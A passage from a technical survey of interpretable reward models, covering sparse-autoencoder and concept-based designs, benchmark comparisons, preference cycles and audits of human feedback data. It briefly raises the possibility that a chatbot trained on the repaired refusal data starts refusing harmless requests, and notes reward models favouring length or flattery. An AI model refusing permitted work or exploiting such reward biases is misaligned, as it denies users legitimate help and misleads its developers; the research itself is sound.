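They also warn about leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name doesn't cover. For example, a network might give two equally honest replies honesty scores of 0.71 and 0.74 because the second is longer. The reward would then favour length through the honesty score. Training on concepts and preferences together encourages leakage whenever the concepts miss something that affects preferences.

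*Preference learning in shades of gray* adds four measured features to an opaque text score: length, toxicity, whether the reply is a refusal, and similarity to the prompt. On a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But the text score can also depend on length, so the weight on the length feature doesn't measure the full effect of length on the reward.

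### Features from a sparse autoencoder

SARM, the model that Zhang and colleagues built with a sparse autoencoder, discovers its dimensions without labels. Training has two stages:

1. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it processes about a billion tokens of web text. For the larger version, an encoder turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, keeps the 192 largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the original numbers from those 192.
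2. They discard the layers above the middle one and put the encoder in their place. They then keep the encoder fixed and train the lower layers and a linear reward head on a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs.

The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, z_k(x,y)$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ at the end of the reply. In form, this is close to a SPoSE embedding with a linear reward head. The loadings are sparse, a feature counts only when it is above zero, and the weights can have either sign. But the features reflect what helps to reconstruct a language model's activations, which may differ from what people notice in a reply.

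GPT-4o named the features using only texts that activated them, which makes naming errors harder to catch. A feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight in the reward, and one for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight. Other names fit less well. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions, and the same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings.

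*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a reward signal to look for features linked to reasoning. The two classes of text it compares differ only modestly on any one feature, and the differences are spread across many. The paper interprets two of the most distinctive features. One responds to mathematical terms such as "matrix" and "theta", and the other to words such as "think" and "remember", but also to common function words. The paper does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning.

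### Does readability cost accuracy?

The developers' own tests suggest that making a reward model interpretable doesn't reduce its performance, but a later test by other researchers found a large drop for one design. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) compared several types of reward model on preference-700K, a large collection of preference pairs. They also tested their own design, a sparse mixture of experts.

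| Readable model | Test | Readable model's score | Opaque model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component, Llama 3 8B | RewardBench, 2025 | 86.9 | 86.2, trained head on the same embedding |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | RewardBench, 2024 | 89.0 | 83.6, the model that supplied its embedding |
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | RewardBench 2, 2025 | 73.6 | 68.4, same size with an untrained encoder |
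| Sparse-autoencoder model tested by Wang and colleagues | preference-700K, 2026 | 75.7 | 83.5, single reward head |
| Sparse mixture of experts | preference-700K, 2026 | 83.8 | 83.5, single reward head |

The first component's score shows that a single direction can match a trained head, but a model with one unnamed direction isn't readable. ArmoRM learned from ratings and preference datasets that its opaque baseline did not use, so the extra data may explain its higher score. SARM's baseline had a randomly initialised layer in place of the pretrained encoder, so the comparison tests the benefit of pretraining more than any loss in performance from readability. An ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer would be a fairer baseline. SARM also scored higher than the 71.8 of an opaque model with 7.5 billion parameters.

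It is unclear which sparse autoencoder model Wang and colleagues tested, because they call it SARM but cite an article about SparseRM, another reward model based on a sparse autoencoder. They also used different training data and a different test from Zhang and colleagues. Still, a gap of eight points is large, and the model's feature descriptions were poor. When a language model judged which texts matched each description, its judgements had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the feature's activity.

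Scores on the original RewardBench are now mainly of historical interest because RewardBench 2 has replaced it. In June 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original, close to the 89.3 of a model with 340 billion parameters. It scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2. In an August 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SARM ranked first on RewardBench 2, narrowly ahead of several opaque models. The comparison does not cover models released in 2026.

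Wang and colleagues' own design has 20 linear reward heads, called experts, and a router that weights them based on the prompt. Extra penalties favor using few experts per prompt and discourage experts from giving similar scores. The penalties lowered accuracy by about one point from the 84.8 scored by the same architecture without them. They also made the experts easier to describe, raising the correlation between descriptions and routing from 0.29 to 0.38.

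But these descriptions, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", are about prompts. They show which expert scores a reply but don't show what in the reply raises its score. Each expert is still a weighted sum of numbers that people can't interpret.

### Changing one dimension alone

A developer who finds that a reward model favours flattery would like to reduce the weight on flattery without affecting anything else. How well this works depends on the reward model's design.

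| Design | Sparse? | Sign of the loadings | Sign of the weights | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Reward Model | No | Either | Non-negative | Discovered, mostly unexamined |
| ArmoRM | No | Either after the verbosity correction | Non-negative | Given in advance |
| Concept bottleneck | No | Either | Either | Given in advance |
| SARM | Yes | Non-negative in practice | Either | Discovered, written by GPT-4o |

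In a Decomposed Reward Model, changing one head's weight doesn't change the other heads' scores, but it changes nearly every reply's reward because nearly every reply has a nonzero score on that head. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so a head that scores long replies higher could equally have scored short ones higher, and developers have to consider both versions.

In ArmoRM, the gating weights add up to one, so raising one weight lowers the others. The attributes also overlap, as their correlation with verbosity shows. Concepts in a concept bottleneck can overlap too. If helpful replies are usually correct, extra weight on helpfulness will also favour correct replies.

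SARM allows the most precise change, because a weight affects only the replies in which its feature is active. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Rewards rose for good replies to safety prompts and hardly changed for other replies. Changing the weight necessarily changes the reward wherever the feature is active, so the useful finding is that the feature was active mainly in good replies to safety prompts.

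Several SARM features represent nearly the same concepts. The paper's examples include separate features for harmful advice, instructions for illegal acts, violence and crime, and the risks of illegal activity. Changing the weight of one doesn't change the others, so a developer has to find the whole group.

Wang and colleagues tested whether changing an expert's weight has the effect its description implies. They trained ten experts on RPR with the criterion in the prompt, then removed the criterion and gave more weight to the expert most associated with it. With all the weight on that expert, more than 60% of the previously wrong choices became right. Giving more weight to random experts also changed many choices, but the associated experts did better.

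They also adapted existing models to seven RPR criteria, using 50 examples per criterion. The sparse mixture of experts improved by 25.8 points to 72.1%, and the sparse-autoencoder model improved by 15.3 points to 64.1%. ArmoRM gained only 0.6 points, reaching 42.9%. This may be because its weights can't be negative, so no mixture of attributes can favour the funnier reply if every attribute scores it lower.

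### Testing what opaque models encode

Developers can also examine a reward model without giving it readable dimensions. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label dialogues with 19 features, such as whether a reply is harmless or eloquent. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon$$

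Here $f_k(t)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ allows for differences between prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the features don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the feature's "imprint" on the reward.

The researchers compared an open-source reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the later version scored harmless replies about two points higher than otherwise similar harmful ones. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but stayed positive. Imprints measure associations, so an unlabelled feature that accompanies harmlessness could account for part of its imprint.

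In 26% of pairs, the reward model still gave the higher score to the reply people had rejected, even after training. Some of these mismatches may be due to errors in the human labels rather than in the model. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the model got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. However, rewriting replies in a more positive tone made the model's scores differ from human choices more often, which suggests that tone also caused some of the errors.

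*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MRMBench, a benchmark that tests a reward model's embedding instead of its reward. The researchers freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its embedding to recognise six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. With one reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier recognised harmful replies with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a Llama 3.1 8B chat model without reward training.

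Some of the scores are hard to interpret. RM-Gemma-2B and UltraRM-13B differ greatly in size, yet their six scores on the easier version are almost the same set of numbers in a different order. This would happen if both classifiers always gave the most common answer and one row of the table had its columns misplaced. Always giving the most common answer would then average 74.4%, slightly more than the 73.5% for an ordinary Llama 2 chat model.

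A high score also shows only that the embedding contains the information, which the reward head may not use. Huo and colleagues try to identify the qualities behind a particular reward score by measuring how close the reply's embedding is to typical embeddings for each quality. But a reply's embedding can be close to that of a typical harmless reply even if the head gives no weight to whatever makes the reply harmless. In a model with readable dimensions and a linear head, developers can check the weight directly.

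### Replacing pairs with three-option judgements

SARM would be the easiest model to adapt to best-of-three choices and three-way rankings. It already gives each reply a single score, so developers could replace the Bradley–Terry loss with the Plackett–Luce loss without changing anything else. ArmoRM's gating network could learn from these comparisons in the same way, but its attribute scores come from ratings. Annotators could instead rank three replies on each attribute, which would take 19 rankings per prompt rather than 57 ratings. However, these rankings wouldn't put replies to different prompts on a common scale, which the verbosity correction requires because it uses correlations across the whole dataset.

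Annotators could label data for a concept bottleneck by picking the most honest of three replies, the most readable, and so on. The rule for choosing which labels to collect would then have to account for three possible answers. The developers would also need to collect overall preferences from people instead of calculating them from the concept labels.

New preference answers would mainly change the weights in a Decomposed Reward Model. They would hardly change the directions, because those depend on how the replies differ and not on which one people chose. Odd-one-out answers could shape the directions if developers looked for directions along which the odd reply differs greatly from the other two, while those two differ little from each other. These directions would still be dense and have arbitrary signs, so developers would need further constraints to make them readable.

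Odd-one-out answers can't replace the labels in ArmoRM or a concept bottleneck, because a person who picks the odd reply doesn't say which attribute made it odd. But they could reveal gaps in the list of attributes. If the attribute scores predict people's answers much less accurately than the noise ceiling allows, people are probably noticing something the list leaves out.

In SARM, odd-one-out answers could show which of the 65,536 features people notice. Developers could define the similarity of two replies as

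$$s(A,B) = \sum_k v_k\, z_k(A)\, z_k(B), \qquad v_k \ge 0$$

and learn the importance $v_k$ of each feature with SPoSE's loss and an L1 penalty on the importances. Features that don't affect people's judgements would tend to drop out, and the reward head could use the rest.

One obstacle is that, as in SPoSE, only shared features count toward similarity. Two replies with 192 active features each, chosen at random from 65,536, would share about 0.6 features on average. Replies to the same prompt should share many more, but two harmful replies might activate different features for harm, so the harm they have in common would not add to their similarity. Developers would therefore need to merge such features before fitting the similarities.

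## Preference cycles and the limits of a single score

Almost every reward model described so far gives each reply a single score. Such scores cannot reproduce some patterns of preference, however good the dimensions used to compute them. These patterns can arise even when every annotator is perfectly consistent.

### The cycle-sum condition

Suppose people compare three replies in pairs. Two-thirds of them choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C, and two-thirds choose C over A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one reply over another equal the difference between their scores. Around the loop, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the differences cancel:

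$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The log-odds of a two-thirds majority are $\ln 2$, so when people's choices form a cycle of three such majorities, the log-odds add up to $3\ln 2$, or about 2.08. This total is called the cycle sum. A single score can fit the preferences exactly only if the cycle sum is zero for every set of three replies.

The best-fitting scores in this case are all equal. Each reply wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so none does better than average. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A model that knew the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637, so using a single score adds about 0.057 nats per comparison. If the model must rank the replies A, B, C, it predicts the majority choice for two pairs and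 the minority choice for the third, which gives an accuracy of 56%, compared with a noise ceiling of 67%.

A score can also fit badly when there is no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part, and notes that preferences with a cyclic part may still be transitive. For example, if 80% of people choose A over B, 80% choose B over C, and 80% choose A over C, the ranking is A, B, C. But scores that fit the first two figures would predict 94% for the third. The best compromise keeps the order but predicts 73%, 73% and 87%.

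Some datasets can't show preference cycles because of how developers build them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a single score always fits if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected replies come independently from two sources. A developer who pairs a "good" generator's outputs with a "bad" one's will therefore find no cyclic part in the data, whatever people's real preferences are.

### Cycles within a person and cycles between people

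The two-thirds cycle can arise from three people who never contradict themselves. The table gives the loadings of three new replies.

| Reply | Warmth | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who cares only about warmth ranks the replies A, B, C. Someone who cares only about detail ranks them B, C, A, and someone who cares only about brevity ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. Averaging the three people's weights doesn't help, because every reply then gets the same score.

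One person could also produce the cycle by judging the first comparison on warmth, the second on detail and the third on brevity. Personal weights could not reproduce those choices, and a personal ideal point couldn't either, since distance from the ideal is also a single score.

Noise also produces cycles, so a single observed cycle is weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Coin-flip answers to the three pairs form a cycle a quarter of the time. If the preferences really are cyclic and each answer matches them two-thirds of the time, that rises only to a third. Researchers need repeated answers to tell the two cases apart. With 20 answers per pair, the expected cycle sum (the log-odds added around the cycle) of 2.08 would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

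Asking a person to rank three replies hides any cycle in that person's preferences, because the person has to put the replies in order. Rankings from different people can still reveal conflicts between them. In the example, only three of the six possible rankings occur, but the best Plackett–Luce scores give all six the same probability, so their log loss is 0.69 nats per ranking higher than that of the true frequencies. Best-of-three questions would not reveal this conflict, because each reply gets a third of the votes, as equal scores predict.

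### How often cycles occur

We searched the literature and found no measured rate of preference cycles in human comparisons of AI responses, either within one person's comparisons or in comparisons pooled across people. The available figures come from elections and from language models acting as judges.

*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) derives a 1 in 16 chance that a large electorate's pooled preferences among three options form a cycle, assuming that every way of dividing voters among the six rankings is equally likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if annotators' rankings follow certain random models, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. At least one cycle can be likely even when most sets of three don't form one. Ten responses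 contain 120 sets of three, so a rate of 1 in 16 would give seven or eight cycles on average.

Real rankings seem to have fewer conflicts than random ones. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds that 86% of the elections it studied have an option that beats every other option head to head. Another 8% have one that ties with some rivals but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other option, which requires a cycle. The share with cycles could be higher, because an election with a clear winner can still have a cycle among the losers. Some of these "elections" are sports results or city rankings rather than votes by people. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) uses a related test for elections that fill several seats, looking for a group of candidates, one for each seat, who all beat everyone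 outside the group. Only 18 of the 1,079 elections in its database had no such group.

When language models act as judges, the rate of preference cycles depends on the model and the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for GPT-4o's graded judgements on Nectar, a dataset of AI responses.

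A low average rate of preference cycles can hide documents where they are common. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) studied judgements of news summaries and found that between 0.8% and 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge. The median document had no cycles, and most cycles came from a few documents, typically ones whose summaries differed only subtly. On fluency, however, one judge produced at least one cycle in 66.7% of documents. This is compatible with the low average rates because the 16 summaries of each document make 560 sets of three, and one cycle among them is enough for the document to count.

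It is unclear how many preference cycles are due to noise. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that if items are evenly spaced in quality and judges follow Bradley–Terry, the share of cycles falls towards zero as the number of items grows, because noise mostly affects comparisons between items of similar quality. With language models as judges, the share stayed roughly constant. But the proof assumes that each new item extends the range of quality. If new items fill the same range more densely, noise alone would keep the share constant.

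### What a richer embedding reveals

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the embedding affects how much of this conflict reaches a reward model. If an embedding maps two replies to the same numbers, the reward head must score them equally, so the scores cannot reflect any preference between them.

Let $p$ be the probability that people prefer one reply to another, and let $\tilde{p}$ be the average of $p$ over all pairs that look the same to the embedding. The excess loss measures how much worse a reward model predicts than a model that knows every $p$. It splits exactly into two parts:

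$$\text{excess loss} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, \tilde{p})\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde{p} \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the loss from predicting with the second probability when the first is correct. The embedding loss comes from distinctions the embedding discards, and the agreement cost comes from preferences it preserves but the scores fail to match.

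Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the two-thirds cycle. Suppose the embedding records one feature, which A and C have and B lacks. B wins a third of its comparisons with A and two-thirds of those with C, so the average is a half. Equal scores fit that average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison. Adding a second feature that separates A from C reduces the embedding loss to zero, but it also exposes the cycle, which raises the agreement cost to 0.057 and leaves the total unchanged.

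The general result needs a mild assumption: if two replies look the same to a larger embedding, they also look the same to a smaller one. This holds whenever developers add dimensions to an existing list. For scores whose predictions stay within certain limits, the researchers prove that

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e + \frac{\ell^2}{2}\,\bar{P}$$

where $e$ is the average squared difference between $p$ and $\tilde{p}$. $\bar{P}$ is the weighted share of sets of three that form a cycle in which every majority exceeds a chosen size, and $\ell$ is the log-odds of a majority of that size. As the embedding grows, $e$ can only fall, and the smallest value that the theorem allows for $\bar{P}$ can only rise. The agreement cost itself may still go down. If everyone follows the same Bradley–Terry scores, for instance, an embedding that distinguishes every reply has no agreement cost, but one that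 blurs some replies together may have a little.

The researchers tested the tradeoff on simulated annotators and three real datasets:

- The simulated annotators belonged to several types whose tastes conflicted in a cycle. Each item had a binary code, and the embedding kept the first few digits.
- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers converted into pairwise preferences.
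- Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi.
- MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot dialogues.

The experiments on real datasets used embeddings from pretrained text models. On all four, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. MT-Bench is the only one of the four datasets that concerns AI responses, and it has few votes per pair, so noise could explain some of its apparent conflict.

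### Choosing the number of dimensions

Dong and colleagues conclude that the best number of dimensions depends on the dataset and that both very small and very large embeddings can be suboptimal. But cycles alone can't make a larger embedding worse. A reward head can still compute any earlier score without using the new dimensions, so adding them never raises the lowest possible total loss. If the total loss does rise, something else must be the cause, such as imperfect training or too little data. In the paper's experiments with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model without a separate reward model, the researchers averaged a fixed model's rewards within each group of replies instead of refitting them. This averaging could also raise the total loss.

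Developers therefore shouldn't remove a dimension just because it exposes disagreement. Without the detail and brevity dimensions, the model of the three people above would score the replies only on warmth and rank them A, B, C. The other two people would still disagree with that ranking, but nobody could tell why from the loadings. Developers can better judge a dimension by whether it improves predictions on new comparisons.

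Training the embedding and the reward together doesn't reliably find the best size either. Dong and colleagues prove that neither the embedding error nor the share of cycles has to fall over repeated rounds in which the language model shifts towards high-reward replies. In their simulation, the total loss grew over ten rounds.

The paper doesn't test sparse or non-negative embeddings, and its results may not carry over to them. The mild assumption requires a 20-dimensional embedding to be part of the 49-dimensional one. With SPoSE this isn't necessarily true, because its dimensions can split or merge when it fits a different number of them. The number of dimensions is also a poor measure of what an embedding can distinguish, since a single decimal number is enough to distinguish a million replies that a binary digit could only sort into two groups.

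The proof also allows any reward head. With a linear head, which readable models need, some agreement is also lost because a weighted sum can't express every preference. If people like some detail but dislike too much, a linear head will fit badly even if nobody's preferences form a cycle. Developers can separate the linear head's limits from conflicts in the preferences by fitting a more flexible head to the same embedding. If that head fits well, any remaining lost agreement reflects conflicts that no score could resolve.

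### Separate scores for different people

If cycles come from pooling consistent people, a separate score for each person or group removes the cycles. In the three-reply example, each person has one non-zero weight and the model predicts every choice correctly. Each score remains as readable as before, but three groups with 49 dimensions each have 147 weights in total. Someone still has to decide which group's score to use when a chatbot can give only one reply.

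Developers may not know which groups exist. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models' choices. When a model's answers mix several consistent orderings, the pooled answers can form cycles, and the paper uses a mixture model to recover the separate orderings. With people, pooled percentages for three pairs would not be enough to identify the groups, because three groups that each have a consistent ordering can produce the same percentages as one population of people who switch criteria. Three-way rankings would help because each records several preferences of the same person, and so would recording which annotator gave each answer.

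This approach can't represent cycles within one person. It also depends on finding real differences in taste, which Eldagla and colleagues failed to do reliably in two datasets of AI responses.

### Models that represent cycles

Another option is to give up the single score. In the General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each reply has an embedding made of pairs of numbers. With one pair $(a, b)$ per reply, the log-odds of preferring reply $i$ to reply $j$ are

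$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Swapping the two replies reverses the sign of the log-odds. If we place A, B and C on a circle of radius 1, each a third of a turn from the next, the formula gives log-odds of 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a 70% probability for each. If $b$ is 1 for every reply, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, which is Bradley–Terry. Giving each reply more pairs of $a$ and $b$ values allows more complicated patterns.

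To test their model, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback by switching the criterion between comparisons, for example from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. Any ranking of three replies gets at least one of the three pairs in a cycle wrong, so a model that gives each reply a single score could not have exceeded 67%. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

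On RewardBench, the model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small Gemma model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark checks whether a model prefers a good reply to a bad one, which doesn't require modeling cycles, so the gains probably have another cause. On RewardBench 2, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between the two kinds of model.

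The model becomes considerably harder to interpret because a reply no longer has a score of its own. Developers can't list what each dimension contributes to a reply's score, only what each pair of dimensions contributes to its comparison with another reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs could capture aspects such as helpfulness or style. But rotating the two numbers in a pair for every reply by the same angle changes no prediction, so neither number needs to have a meaning. Making the numbers non-negative would limit the rotations, but then a model with one pair couldn't represent cycles. All the replies would lie within a quarter of the circle, where they have a definite order.

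Huang and colleagues keep more of the readability by adding a cyclic part to an ordinary score:

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

where $v_i$ is a short embedding and $W$ is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when the replies swap places. This also helps when one reply beats three others that form a cycle. A General Preference Model with one pair of numbers can't represent that, since the three would have to lie within half a circle of the best reply and so couldn't form a cycle. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid beat the best alternative by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama.

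People can read the score $r$ like any other score only if the cyclic part contains no information about overall quality. This requires the embeddings $v$ to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Some replies may therefore win more often because of the part that is supposed to be purely cyclic. Developers could correct this without changing any prediction by subtracting each prompt's average embedding from $v$ and adding the resulting difference to $r$.

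A more readable version could use named loadings instead of $v$. The matrix $W$ would then contain one weight for each pair of dimensions. For the three replies in the table, a weight of 0.23 each for warmth over detail, detail over brevity, and brevity over warmth reproduces the two-thirds cycle exactly. But with 49 dimensions there are 1,176 weights, and an L1 penalty would have to remove most of them to make the list readable.

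Developers also need a different way to train a chatbot if no reply has its own score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes Nash learning, which looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats, while keeping the chatbot close to its starting point. In the two-thirds cycle, a chatbot that initially produced the replies equally often would still give each one a third of the time. Koriyama and Liang's own method repeatedly moves from the current reply to one that people tend to prefer. They prove that if preferences are close to what a single score can represent, the first step of either method nearly matches ordinary reward-based training, and the cyclic part of the preferences starts to matter only from the second step. In that case, a readable score would still explain most of what the chatbot learned.

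### Training cycles away

The last approach treats cycles as errors. For a model that predicts each pair separately, developers could add the square of the cycle sum to the loss, which would push its predictions towards consistency with a single score. The penalty would always be zero for a model that already uses a single score.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PreResQ-R1*, train a model to judge the quality of images and videos, with a reward of 1.0 if it puts three items in the right order and 0.3 otherwise. This reward encourages the model to get all three pairs right at once. They say it suppresses cyclic inconsistencies, but the model gives each item a numerical score, and scores can't form a cycle.

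Developers can also remove preferences that form cycles from the training data of language-model judges, as *ELSPR* (2025) does. It notes that earlier attempts to reduce cycles with six prompt templates had achieved little. Repairing the final ranking seems less useful. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* compared simple win rates with a method that removes cycles with the smallest possible change to the preferences. The method agreed with human ratings better than win rates did for one judge, but no better for the other three. The paper recommends using cycles to find unreliable documents instead.

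Removing cycles keeps the reward model as readable as any other single-score model, but its explanation may leave out a real conflict. If a developer deletes the votes for C over A in the three-person example, the remaining data support the ranking A, B, C. This matches the ranking of the person who cares about warmth and puts the favourite reply of the person who cares about brevity last. The weights would be easy to read, but they would show a preference for warmth that only one of the three people has.

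## What readable representations change in alignment

Readable dimensions take work to learn, name and test, so they are worth having only if they help developers build AI systems that behave better. Researchers have claimed that readable features expose faults in feedback data, that human-like representations make values easier to learn, and that comparing representations predicts the side effects of training. The evidence for each claim comes from a different kind of system, none of which is a reward model with sparse, non-negative dimensions learned from three-option comparisons, so the results apply to such a model only indirectly.

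### Finding faults in feedback data

A developer can look for faults in a preference dataset before training anything on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each of two replies into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.
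2. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes how the replies differ, for example that one refuses the request. A smaller model sees only that description and judges which reply fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

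The features are sparse and can be positive or negative. A positive value means that the first reply has more of some quality, and a negative value means that the second has more.

The test in the second step is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, even though a description with that correlation explains only 3% of the variation in its feature. The average correlation was 0.33. About 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with 5 when the researchers used principal components, as in Decomposed Reward Models.

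Movva and colleagues removed prompts with a single correct answer, such as maths problems, from seven datasets, and report how well the features predict people's choices on five of them. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an opaque reward model. For votes from Chatbot Arena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, they achieved only 30%, so a developer who read the features would miss most of what a reward model learns from that dataset.

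The table shows some of the preferences they found.

| Dataset | What one reply does | Change in its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual content | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
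| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

In the Chatbot Arena pairs with the highest values for refusal, one reply rightly refused a toxic request, and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply. HH-RLHF annotators had the opposite preference, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

When the researchers read the pairs behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence that the annotators don't care about the environment, especially as 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn from these pairs to penalise sustainability where it does matter.

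Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features therefore reflect some of people's stated reasons, but the 33% rate for inactive features shows that the model counted loose matches.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices. They took ten preferences from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 from their own method, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also didn't find the preference for unsafe replies in Chatbot Arena. But they note that a third method, which clusters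 a language model's descriptions, had found votes for unsafe replies there too, so sparse features are not the only way to find this fault.

The first two steps don't use people's choices, so developers can run them before paying to collect any. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction but got their replies differently. PRISM took its replies from 21 language models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four replies with diverse values, and those differ mostly in content. A developer who plans to fit a reward head could use these two steps to check whether warmth and detail vary separately in the replies.

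### Repairing the data

To repair the Chatbot Arena data, Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs with the largest values for refusal and swapped the chosen and rejected replies. They trained a small reward model on the data with and without the swaps. The swaps raised accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Changes in accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

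The reward model became better at favouring refusals after training on only 1,000 labels that favour them, taken from two data releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes before filtering. Its other abilities didn't suffer. The improvement itself is unsurprising given the labels, so these two details are more useful. The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. These figures are for the reward model, not for a chatbot trained with it, which might start refusing harmless requests.

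An ordinary classifier can find refusals once someone suspects they are the problem. The researchers used a language model to identify explicit refusals and found them in 8.8% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. The sparse features were useful mainly because they pointed to refusals without anyone having to suspect them first.

The same labels affect how people rank chatbots. The researchers recalculated the Chatbot Arena ratings after swapping the 1,000 pairs, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

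Readable features also let developers choose which preferences to personalise. In Community Alignment, people disagreed most about whether to use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight for this feature alone raised the area under the ROC curve by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations per person. The gain is small, but Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal weights on the same dataset. Restricting personalisation to formatting also avoids showing people only the political views they already hold.

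Developers can also look for faults after training. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a sparse version of a trained model's activations to estimate what feedback the model had learned to expect, then compares the estimates with the real feedback.

### Do human-like similarities help a system learn values?

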